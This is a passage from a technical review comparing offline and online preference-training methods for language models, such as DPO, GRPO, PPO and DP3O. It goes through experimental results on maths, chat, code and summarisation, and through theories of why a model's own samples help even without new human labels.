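| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

On Math500, offline DPO gained 6.3 points and online DPO gained 11.3. Refreshing the copy every 100 steps was enough to match the online score. The last four rows are too close to rank, since their standard errors are 1.1 to 1.3 points on Math500 and 4.3 to 5.3 on AMC23. The clearest gap is on the NuminaMath problems, where offline DPO trails the other trained models by 2.4 to 3.2 points and the standard errors are about half a point. These errors reflect variation between sampled solutions, so they don't measure how much the results of a second training run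 would differ.

The maths comparison is confounded because the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference model during training, while the offline run kept it fixed. Updating the reference model lets the policy move further from its starting point at the same β. The researchers couldn't just drop these updates, because online DPO with a fixed reference model was more likely to collapse into very short answers and lose accuracy. Early in training, the model's shorter answers were more often correct, and in unstable runs this bias towards short answers became extreme.

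The chat experiments don't have this problem, because every DPO run kept the reference model fixed and used the same β and learning rate. The prompts were 1,000 real user requests to ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored the responses in every run, including the offline one. Two judges, GPT-4-1106 and GPT-4o, compared the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

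| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

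(The original table has the headings of its two middle columns swapped. The figures here follow a later table in the same paper, which repeats two of the rows under the correct headings.)

The gap between offline and online training is much larger in chat than in maths. With GPT-4o as the AlpacaEval judge, offline DPO gained 7.4 points and online DPO gained 30.8. Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable for chat, where a full pass through the prompts takes only 32 steps.

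Some of the online gain could come from exploiting the reward model, which gives higher scores to long answers. Responses grew longer during online and semi-online chat training. But length alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large, because the researchers selected checkpoints by a length-normalised reward and the AlpacaEval score also corrects for length.

Online training also made the maths models' outputs less varied. The entropy of the next-token distribution, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, fell sharply in every run except offline DPO. Offline DPO may not be a real exception, because the researchers measured entropy on the training responses, which in that run came from the frozen copy. Adding an entropy bonus to the loss did not reliably fix the problem. Entropy fell less in the chat models than in the maths models.

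Likelihood displacement was not a serious problem in the online and semi-online maths runs. The log-probabilities of the winning responses did not fall much, and adding a supervised term to the loss did not help.

The gains were specific to what the reward measured. Online DPO on chat prompts alone reduced Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both kinds of prompt gave 57.3% on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as judge. That AlpacaEval score was slightly higher than the score from training on chat prompts alone.

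### A simulated judge

The reward model in the chat experiments came from outside, so they don't tell us whether online training helps when both methods have only the same preference pairs to learn from. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this with a simulated judge in place of human raters. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human preference pairs and treated its verdicts as the truth. They called this model the "golden" judge. The experiment then had four steps:

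1. The golden judge relabelled every pair in the original dataset.
2. The offline method trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. The online method trained a smaller preference model, the proxy, on the same pairs. The policy then wrote new pairs, and the proxy labelled them.
4. The golden judge compared each policy's responses with those of a strong fixed baseline.

The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters, and both methods used the IPO loss. The online method had no information about the golden judge's preferences beyond the offline pairs.

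The researchers plotted the win rate of many checkpoints against their KL divergence from the starting model. As the KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, which is the usual sign of over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones. Their best win rates were also higher on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat from Chatbot Arena. The advantage was largest for summarisation and helpfulness.

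Differences in tuning are unlikely to explain this result. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, values of β and training lengths for the offline method, but only one configuration for the online method. However, that configuration came partly from earlier work that had tuned it extensively on the summarisation task.

#### Shuffling the online data

Online training produces more varied responses than the original dataset contains, and this variety could have accounted for its whole advantage. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run. Training on the pairs in their original order would repeat the online run, so they shuffled the pairs before training on them offline. The prompts, responses and labels were the same, and only the order differed.

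Shuffling removed most of the advantage. Policies trained on the shuffled data did little better than those trained on the original offline pairs, except on the Chatbot Arena data, where they came close to the online policies. The timing of the right responses therefore mattered, as well as their presence in the dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits the later finding that a copy of the policy can be a few steps old without hurting DPO.

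This result depends partly on the loss and model size. When the researchers used supervised training on the winning responses instead of IPO, shuffled data worked about as well as online data. As policies grew to as many as 11 billion parameters, the gap between shuffled and online training narrowed on two of the three tasks. The gap between ordinary offline and online training narrowed more slowly.

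#### Training on better responses

Another possible explanation was that the original responses were poor. To test this, the researchers used a fully trained online policy to generate both responses in every pair, and the golden judge labelled them. Offline training on these pairs improved the starting model only slightly, and it still performed far worse than the policy that generated the data.

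Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model. This is compatible with the finding of Pan and colleagues that better winning responses improve DPO, because Tang and colleagues used responses that were better but also much further from what the starting model would write.

#### Good classifiers, worse writers

A policy trained with IPO or DPO can act as a classifier by picking whichever response in a pair has the higher log-ratio. On the original pairs, offline policies agreed with the golden judge 60% to 70% of the time. Online policies agreed slightly less than half the time, yet they wrote better responses. Classification accuracy was also only weakly related to win rate among the offline policies. A falling offline loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is learning to write better responses.

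The proxy was a better classifier than either kind of policy, with an accuracy of about 70% to 90% on its training pairs. It became less accurate on the online policy's responses as that policy moved away from the original data. The probabilities of the winning responses in the original pairs fell in all runs, and most in the offline ones.

These experiments isolate the effect of online responses well, but the simulation may overstate the benefit of online training. The proxy learned from the judgements of another model in the same family, and it may predict those judgements more accurately than an ordinary reward model predicts human ones. Tang and colleagues also did not give offline and online training equal computing time, and their models were small by current standards.

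### PPO and DPO on dialogue and code

Xu and colleagues compared complete training procedures instead of changing one element at a time. On a dialogue dataset with Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to DPO's in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with ties in the rest. PPO had a smaller lead, 36% to 28%, over iterative DPO, which trains each round on new responses from the latest model.

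On a safety dataset, DPO's results depended heavily on the model it started from. When that model had been fine-tuned on general instructions, only 55.4% of its responses were safe after DPO. Fine-tuning it on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the figure to 71.8%, and also removing pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8%. PPO achieved at least 99.5% from either starting model. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but an evaluation model rated the responses as much less helpful than PPO's.

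The largest differences were in competitive programming, where Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-34B. For each CodeContests problem, the model writes 1,000 programs, and ten are chosen for submission using public tests. The problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes the hidden tests. On APPS, the model gets five attempts per problem.

| Method | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
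|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.2% | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| DPO | 0.0% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

In these experiments, PPO's reward came from running each program on the training problems' own tests, not from a reward model. This reward matched the benchmark's scoring almost perfectly, so the results provide little evidence about online training with a reward model learned from preferences.

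The CodeContests results are also weak evidence against offline training in general, because the DPO model was trained on an especially unfavourable kind of offline data. The pairs consisted of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not programs that the model had written. After one pass over these pairs, the model produced meaningless fragments of code.

Iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning, even though it trained on the model's own programs and labelled them with the same tests as PPO. New responses and accurate labels were evidently not enough. Part of the reason may be that the model often failed to write any correct program for a problem. In those cases on APPS, the researchers used a solution from the dataset as the winner, which meant training on responses from another source again. The DPO loss itself is probably not the cause, since online DPO matched GRPO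 in the later maths experiments.

PPO also needed careful tuning to succeed. On introductory APPS problems, a basic version with a batch size of 64 scored only 18.0%, less than half the score of supervised fine-tuning. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model to 44.4%. PPO's benefit also depended on model size. With the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama, PPO scored 29.4% on these problems, slightly below the 30.0% for supervised fine-tuning.

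### Null results and reversals

Online training can do worse than offline training when its labels are unreliable. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared offline and iterative DPO using the same initial pairs, labelled by a simulated judge. Iterative DPO fitted a reward model to those pairs and used it to label new responses over three rounds. They then repeated the experiment with some of the original labels flipped. The table gives win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, averaged over comparisons with the starting model and with the dataset's preferred responses.

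| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 41.2% | 61.8% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 44.2% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, iterative DPO beat offline DPO by more than nine points, though it only moved ahead in the third and final round. Its lead shrank to about five points when 30% of the labels were wrong. When 45% were wrong, making the labels barely better than random, offline DPO still improved slightly on the starting model, but iterative DPO made the model much worse because the same faulty reward model labelled the new responses in every round.

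Iterative training took 2.67 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO. Zhang, Zhou and Cai also tested an offline method that trains on the reward model's estimated probabilities as well as the original labels. It reached 68.0% in 1.55 hours, closing about half of the gap without any new responses.

Results also vary with the task and the size of the model. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using the same code for every method. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online variant of GRPO scored 58.0% and DPO scored 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, the online method scored 32.5% and DPO 34.0%, although the online run cost 46 times as much. On MATH, a harder benchmark that none of the models had trained on, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 26.58% with online training and 26.50% with DPO, so the experiment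 found no clear difference in how well the two methods transfer. Li did not run online training on the 3- or 7-billion-parameter models, so we can't tell whether the gap grows with size.

The choice of online algorithm mattered more than the choice between online and offline. Two other GRPO variants scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, both below DPO. Li also used different training signals, training DPO on preference pairs and the online methods on rewards for new answers.

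Offline training did better than online training in one recent experiment. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on pairs of its own responses. They used an external reward model to choose the pairs in both the offline and online versions. On seven Danish benchmarks, offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 points and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and fluctuated more. The researchers suspect that online training amplified the reward model's biases.

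This difference is small, and the two methods didn't have equal resources. The offline version selected each pair from 64 responses, but limited computing power restricted the online version to 16. The best response in a larger pool is usually better. The experiment covered one language and one model, and the researchers describe the result as suggestive.

The choice of benchmark may also explain much of the disagreement with the Meta results. The Danish benchmarks test skills such as reading comprehension and factual knowledge, whereas the reward model scores the quality of whole responses. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, online DPO on chat prompts had already reduced maths accuracy. An online method can raise its reward more than an offline method does without improving scores on a benchmark that measures something else.

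*CROCO* also tested offline pairs written by a different, weaker model. When training covered seven languages together, these pairs gave an average gain of about 0.2 points, compared with about 0.4 for the model's own responses. But on Danish, the weaker model's responses gave a larger gain, 1.7 points instead of 1.1. This is at most weak evidence that a model's own responses are better for offline training, especially as the two sets of responses also differed in quality.

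Another objection is that DPO may not be the best offline method. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that offline losses without DPO's weaknesses might change the comparison in some settings. Li tested 19 alternatives to DPO on GSM8K, with five runs each, and none was significantly better after correction for multiple comparisons. The best of them, ORPO, which combines a preference loss with supervised training, scored 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO. With so few runs, a four-point difference can be real and still fail a strict significance test. It would be nearly half the size of the gap between DPO and the online method, so a better offline loss could still narrow that gap.

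### What a fair comparison must hold equal

A fair comparison must give both methods the same information. A test of whether online training makes better use of a fixed set of human labels must train the reward model on those labels alone, as the simulated-judge experiments did. If the reward model comes from elsewhere, it should also label the offline pairs, as it did in the Meta chat experiments. Collecting fresh labels during training adds information that the offline method lacks, so any benefit from them does not show that online training makes better use of a fixed set.

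The quality of the reward model affects the comparison even when both methods use the same one, because an offline method uses it on a fixed set of responses, while an online method keeps optimising against it as the policy changes. The label-flipping experiment shows that the ranking of two methods can reverse as the labels get worse. A comparison should therefore report the reward model's accuracy, including on responses from late in training, and ideally use several reward models of different quality.

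Two policies trained with the same β can move different distances from the reference model. β may also mean different things in different algorithms. In the Meta maths experiments, for example, the KL coefficient was 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO. Plotting performance against the measured KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did, avoids this problem and shows whether one method is better or only stopped closer to its peak.

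Comparisons should also account for computing time. Online training has to generate and score responses throughout the run, which made it about three times as slow in one experiment above and 46 times as expensive in another. With the same budget, an offline method could choose its pairs from more responses, train a larger model or try more settings. Comparing the methods after equal numbers of training steps is useful for studying why they differ, but someone choosing between them needs to know what each achieves with the same budget.

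Each method should also get a similar amount of tuning and the same rule for choosing the final checkpoint. PPO's rise from 18.0% to 44.4% on APPS is larger than most of the differences between offline and online training reported here. Experiments need repeated runs too, because many reported gaps are no larger than the difference that changing the random seed can produce. Li trained the same 3-billion-parameter model twice with DPO, changing only the seed, and got 16.5% and 12.4%.

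The judge should be independent of the reward model, and one judge may not be enough. On Arena-Hard, semi-online DPO with a refresh every 10 steps beat offline DPO by 21.1 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but by only 4.8 points when GPT-4o judged the same two models.

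## Why the model's own samples help without new human labels

Online training beat offline training in experiments by Tang and colleagues, even though it used no new human judgements. They fitted a reward model to a fixed set of preference pairs, then used it to label new responses written by the policy. These labels couldn't contain any information about human preferences that was missing from both the original pairs and the starting model.

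### The information puzzle

A reward model and the labels it produces can contain no more information about what raters prefer than the labelled pairs it was trained on. This follows from the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, because the reward model and its labels are computed from those pairs without further access to the raters' preferences. They may well contain less, since fitting a reward model compresses thousands of verdicts into one scoring function. It is therefore puzzling that training on the model's own samples helps without new human labels. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) set out the problem in these terms in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* and tested possible explanations.

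In many other uses of reinforcement learning, the learner gets new information from its surroundings. A robot that takes a step, for example, learns whether the floor is slippery. When a language model writes a token, the only effect, known in advance, is that the text gains that token. Given a reward model, one could in principle calculate the best policy without sampling, by working backwards from every complete response. There are too many possible texts to do this in practice, so sampling saves computation, but it provides no new facts about the raters.

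Scores from a verifier or a reward model trained on other data add outside information, so it is unsurprising that the model's own samples help in those cases. The inequality also limits only the information in the data, so one training method can still use more of that information than another.

### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions the detour through a reward model changes nothing. In the simplest version there is no reference model, and an entropy bonus H(π), which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely, replaces the KL penalty. Every policy π defines a reward function of its own, r_π(y) = log π(y | x). The theorem has two assumptions:

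- The reward models can express exactly the same reward functions as the policies, so the set of reward models R equals the set of all r_π.
- Every optimisation reaches its optimum.

Both methods begin by maximising the Bradley-Terry likelihood, the sum over pairs of log σ( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ). The online method searches over reward models and the offline method over policies, but by assumption these are the same functions. They therefore find the same best fit, which means that the fitted reward r̂ and the fitted policy π̂ satisfy

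r̂(y) = log π̂(y | x)

The online method still has to train a policy on this reward. Its objective is

expected r̂(y) + H(π) = expected [ log π̂(y | x) − log π(y | x) ] = −KL(π ‖ π̂)

where y is sampled from π. The highest possible value is zero, and the policy reaches it only when π equals π̂. Reinforcement learning has arrived at the policy that the offline method found directly.

A second theorem gives the same result for DPO and RLHF with a reference model. It also assumes that the network can represent the policies that fit the pairs best, with and without the reference model in the loss.

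Neither theorem requires good coverage or a minimum number of pairs. This is consistent with the three-response example, in which many policies had the same DPO loss. When several solutions tie, they are the same solutions for both methods, but the theorem doesn't determine which one each method will reach. Real training also stops short of the optimum, and a network that outputs one score per response may learn differently from one that outputs a probability for every token.

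### A gap where the theorem predicts none

To test the prediction, Swamy and colleagues made offline and online training as similar as they could. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss and the same settings for both methods. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy and was trained on the same human preference pairs. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest became the winner and loser.

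GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates, averaged over three training runs:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the pairs | 52.2% | not reported |
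| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online DPO did about six points better than offline DPO when both started from the same fine-tuned model and took the same number of gradient steps. With the smaller model, a round of online DPO after offline DPO also helped much more than a second pass over the original pairs. GPT-4o's preferences probably don't explain all of the improvement, because the extra online round also improved a measure that combines the fit to the human preferences with the KL penalty.

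These runs were online only in a loose sense, because the policy generated all its responses in one batch before training on them, and these were not replaced as it changed. Lanchantin and colleagues would have called the run from the fine-tuned model offline. The six-point gap therefore measures the benefit of replacing the human-labelled pairs, which came from a variety of other models, with newly labelled responses from the starting model. The online method also had 25 responses to choose from, and Pan and colleagues found that better winning responses improve DPO, so some of the gap could come from that selection.

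### Five explanations and their tests

#### The policy's own samples are valuable in themselves

Tang and colleagues concluded that training on the policy's own responses is inherently useful in some way. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels come from a reward model trained on the old pairs, so it's unclear how these responses would help. They offer only the information argument against Tang and colleagues' explanation, and no experiment.

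That argument can't explain why shuffling the online data removed most of the advantage in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Training on the model's own samples may still help by making better use of the available information.

#### Offline training regularises badly

According to coverage theory, the gap arises because DPO has weak control over responses outside its data. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes but doubt that it explains the whole gap. Adding an online KL penalty to DPO did not make it match PPO, and SimPO, an offline method with no reference model in its loss, does well on several benchmarks. Their own two methods also performed differently despite using the same regulariser.

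Using the DPO loss for both offline and online training doesn't make the regularisation equally effective, because the loss limits the policy's log-ratios only on the responses used for training. When the policy generates those responses itself, the loss limits the log-ratios where the policy puts most of its probability.

#### Online training is easier to optimise

Offline training might get stuck in poor solutions that online training avoids, even though both methods used the same loss and number of steps. One possible reason is that redundant data can make a problem easier to solve. Extra digits in a sudoku help even if the original ones already determined the answer, and labelled samples might help a policy in the same way.

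Swamy and colleagues tested this by adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data. According to the later version of the paper, the win rate rose only from 56.1% to 56.6% with the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% with the larger one. Adding more redundant samples helped little, but there may already have been enough of them, so the test doesn't show that the original samples were useless for optimisation.

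#### Reward models can learn from more varied data

The best public reward models learn from a wide range of responses, and policies may be less able to use such variety. If that explains the gap between online and offline DPO, narrower data should shrink it. The researchers tested this with a new dataset in which the fine-tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o chose the winner. Online DPO still scored higher, at 58.8% when started from the fine-tuned model and 65.2% when started from the offline DPO model, compared with 56.8% for offline DPO.

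Swamy and colleagues emphasise the last figure, which shows that a reward model trained on narrow data can still improve a DPO policy by more than eight points. But the gap between the two methods that started from the fine-tuned model fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. They consider this unsurprising, because here the online method only relabels responses from the same model. The drop also suggests that the source of the responses accounted for part of the original gap. It is unclear how much, because the labeller for the new dataset also changed to GPT-4o, which was the judge too.

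#### Reward models generalise better

A separate reward model may be better than DPO's implicit reward at scoring unfamiliar responses. To test this, the researchers compared three scorers trained on the same pairs: an ordinary reward model, a policy trained with the DPO loss, and a policy trained with that loss but without a reference model. The table shows the likelihood of held-out human preferences under each scorer. A scorer that always gave even odds would get 0.5.

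| Scorer | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Policy log-probability, no reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |

The researchers then used each scorer to pick the best of up to 25 summaries written by either the fine-tuned model or the DPO model. With enough summaries to choose from, the ranking of the scorers matched the table.

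The test supported this explanation, but generalisation to unfamiliar text can't be the root cause, because the ordinary reward model was already better on responses like those it had trained on. Something else makes a separate scorer easier to learn, even with the same network, starting point and training pairs.

### Simple scorers and complicated writers

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a response is often simpler than writing one, and call this difference a generation-verification gap. Checking a completed sudoku takes much less work than solving it, and recognising a good summary may take less work than writing one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they are large enough to represent both. A few thousand preference pairs might therefore be enough to train a model to score responses well, but too few to train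 it to write them well.

A reward function can be much easier to learn than its matching policy, even though rewards and policies are equivalent. Suppose a summary gets a reward of 1 if it mentions a particular fact and 0 if it doesn't. The reward model only has to detect the fact. The policy has to choose an opening word before the fact has appeared, so it has to learn how likely each opening is to lead to a summary that mentions the fact.

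Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model mentions the fact in 50% of summaries that open with word A and 10% of those that open with word B. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each opening by the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations. This average is about 11,000 for A and 2,200 for B, so if the reference model were equally likely to use either opening, the best policy would choose A about five times as often as B. The reward function has no term for opening words. The preference for A comes from combining the reward with how often the reference model mentions the fact after each opening, and the policy has to learn a similar preference at every token.

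DPO must learn all of this from the pairs, because its implicit reward is a sum of token log-ratios. The two-stage method learns only the simple scorer from the pairs and learns the rest through reinforcement learning, which can use as many samples as the computing budget allows. In effect, it searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple scorer, while DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two-stage method finds the policy in this smaller set that best fits the pairs, provided the reinforcement learning step is exact and the policy class includes an optimal policy for every simple scorer.

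One experiment varied the size of the reward model to test whether summaries are easier to judge than to write. A much smaller reward model chose among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy almost as well as one the same size as the policy. A reward model larger than the policy did no better, while larger policies wrote better summaries. These results fit the explanation that judging is easier than writing, although a network's size is only a rough guide to the complexity of what it has learned.

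### Shorter summaries and a harder reward

If the explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging a response is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues tried to create this situation in two ways.

The first experiment made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of five tokens instead of 53. With a one-token response, the reward and the best policy would be equally complicated, because there would be no later tokens to plan for. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. In the paper's later version, a further round of online DPO raised the win rate from offline DPO's 21.9% to 23.2%. This gain of about one point compares with 9.6 points for the smaller model on ordinary summaries. The lower overall win rates for two-word summaries don't explain the difference, because the online gain was 8% of what offline DPO had gained over the fine-tuned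 model, compared with 41% for ordinary summaries.

The other test made judging harder by using ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. The scorer isn't given the human reference for a new post, so to predict the metric perfectly it would have to infer that reference. A model that could do that could also produce a summary with a perfect score by copying the reference. Offline DPO scored 0.354 on this metric and online DPO 0.352. A second pass of offline DPO reached 0.358, so there was still some room for improvement.

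Both predictions were correct, but rival explanations predict the same results. Coverage theory also predicts a smaller gap for two-word summaries, because there are far fewer plausible ones than full-length summaries, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A reward model without access to the reference text will predict ROUGE-L poorly, so if online training succeeds because its reward model is accurate, it should bring no gain on ROUGE-L, whether or not simplicity explains the accuracy.

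In a third experiment, reported in the 2025 version, Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the human-labelled summarisation pairs and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 win-rate points between offline and online DPO. The later version omits this experiment, and its full-dataset results show a gap of only about six points, so the larger figure needs some caution. If their explanation is right, the gap should disappear with unlimited data, because the pairs would then determine the writer as well as the scorer. The researchers infer that summarisation would need far more pairs than the dataset contains. The constant gap is compatible with their explanation, but a gap that shrank as the data grew would have confirmed it.

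### Moving the reward model's benefit offline

If a separate reward model is easier to learn, offline training might be able to use one too. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues published distilled preference probability policy optimisation (DP3O), the offline method that closed about half of the gap in their simulation. It fits a reward model to the fixed pairs, then uses that model's probabilities to soften the labels on the same pairs.

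Let p̂ be the reward model's probability that the recorded winner is better, and let p be the probability implied by the policy's log-ratios. DPO pushes p towards 1 on every pair. DP3O gives it a target of

t = α + (1 − α) p̂

and minimises −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p). The coefficient α sets how much weight the recorded label gets, and with α = 1 the method is ordinary DPO. If p̂ is 0.7 and α is 0.5, the target is 0.85. A policy that already predicts the winner with 90% confidence would then become less confident, whereas DPO would keep increasing its confidence.

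A single label doesn't show how close a preference was, but a reward model can estimate this from similar pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the reward model's probabilities were exactly correct, the training loss would vary no more across datasets than DPO's does, and usually less. But errors in the reward model introduce a bias that grows as α falls.

One additional run in their simulation lets us separate the effect of the reward model from the effect of the policy's own responses. In that run, the policy wrote new responses as usual, but its implicit reward, rather than a separate reward model, labelled them. The table adds the results to the earlier win rates for clean labels.

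| Source of the preference signal | Trained on the fixed pairs | Trained on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, or the policy's implicit reward on new responses | 63.3% (DPO) | 66.8% |
| Separate reward model, choosing a winner and a loser | not tested | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |
| Separate reward model, giving probabilities | 68.0% (DP3O) | 74.3% (iterative DP3O) |

The reward model raised the win rate by 4.7 points on the fixed pairs, and by 5.9 points on the policy's own responses even without soft labels. Using the policy's own responses also helped in both available comparisons, by 3.5 points without a separate reward model and by 6.3 points with one that gave soft labels. Zhang and colleagues are right that the reward model matters, but calling DP3O comparable to iterative DPO is generous, since half of the gap remains.

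These numbers come from a small experiment with 4,700 training prompts and no reported margins of error. The policy also wrote eight responses per prompt, and the scorer picked the best and worst, so this selection may again explain some of the apparent benefit of training on its own responses. On larger models, DP3O scored only modestly higher than DPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0, with 17.6% against 15.1% for Mistral-7B and 19.3% against 18.2% for Llama-3-8B. The DPO figures were taken from an earlier paper. Neither model's MT-Bench score improved.

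DP3O improves training without new human labels or new responses. Its soft labels come entirely from the original pairs, just as an online learner's labels do. DPO must therefore leave some of the information in its own dataset unused.

Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO's implicit reward is too flexible and fits noise. To test this, they randomised the labels on the training pairs. After three passes, DPO had memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while an ordinary reward model of the same size did no better than guessing. They attribute the difference to the output layers, which have about 103 million parameters in the policy and 2,000 in the reward model. That comparison leaves out the rest of the network, which has more than a billion parameters in both. The implicit reward also adds up changes over hundreds of tokens, so it may simply change faster at the same learning rate.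 The experiment shows that DPO memorised noise more readily under these settings, but it doesn't rule out a reward model doing the same with longer training.

This account is largely compatible with the generation-verification gap, because in both, preference pairs determine a scorer more easily than a policy. They differ on whether reinforcement learning is needed afterwards. Swamy and colleagues see no obvious way to restrict the search to policies that are optimal for simple scorers, other than fitting such a scorer and optimising against it. DP3O pushes the policy to agree with the scorer only on the fixed pairs, and leaves the policy's probabilities on other responses as undetermined as DPO does. That could be why DP3O captures only part of the benefit.

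### When reward learning should beat DPO

A separate reward model isn't always an advantage. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) analyses which method should perform better when the networks can't represent everything they need to. It first assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so that only the networks' limits matter. It measures performance by the true reward minus the usual KL penalty.

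| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are equally good | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can win |

Reinforcement learning can't recover information in the preference pairs that a limited reward model fails to capture. If the reward model can't detect factual errors, for example, no amount of training on its scores will teach the policy to avoid them, but DPO could still teach this directly from the pairs.

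A different problem arises when the network can't represent the ideal policy. Suppose it can represent only two others. Given the true reward, RLHF picks the one that scores higher on its objective. DPO picks the one whose log-ratios better predict the preference labels on responses from the reference model, and this may be the worse policy. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can't always fix this, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss approximate the RLHF objective.

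RLHF and offline DPO also give equally good policies when neither the reward model nor the policy network can represent the true reward, provided both can represent the same set of rewards. Online DPO can beat both methods in this case because it fits preferences on responses sampled from the current policy. But in this theory, these responses get new labels from the true preferences, so online DPO's advantage comes with new information and doesn't explain why labels from an old reward model help.

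Small experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) agreed with the theory. RLHF did better than online DPO when the researchers gave it a perfect reward model and froze half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model. Which of these situations is closer to ordinary practice depends on the task and can't be determined from the theory.

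#### Fewer pairs for a simple reward

Shi and colleagues also consider limited data, and they formalise the idea of a simple scorer. In their example, a response has two tokens and is described by d features, but the part of the reward that depends on the first token uses only k of them. A reward model can take advantage of this, but all d features can matter to the policy because the best first-token probabilities also depend on what is likely to follow, as in the example of the two opening words.

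With n preference pairs, the squared error in the reward differences is then at most proportional to

k log(d) / n for a reward model that looks for a small set of features

and at least proportional to

d / n for DPO's implicit reward

With 1,000 features of which ten matter, k log(d) is about 69. If the constants were equal, the reward model would need about one fourteenth as many pairs as the DPO model for the same accuracy. The separation is real because no way of fitting the DPO model can get below its limit.

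The result applies to a rather special reward model. Searching for the best small set of features quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows, and the error bound for a practical alternative shrinks only with √( k log(d) / n ). The lower limit on DPO's error holds once n is around d² or more, which is a million pairs in this example. With that many pairs, and ignoring constants, the practical method's bound is about 0.008, compared with 0.001 for DPO. The proof therefore shows no advantage for the practical method in the range where DPO's limit applies. Developers also don't normally fit reward models with either method.

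Shi and colleagues provide more direct evidence from actual training. They trained ordinary reward models and DPO models on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs about safety and answer quality. The reward models predicted preferences better than the DPO models when pairs were scarce, which agrees with Swamy and colleagues' results on held-out verdicts.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

Existing results leave three possible explanations for the online advantage. A separate reward model may make better use of the preference pairs, reinforcement learning may limit the search to policies that suit a simple scorer, and the policy's own responses may provide training signal where it is needed. All three could contribute, so it is more useful to ask how much each one does.

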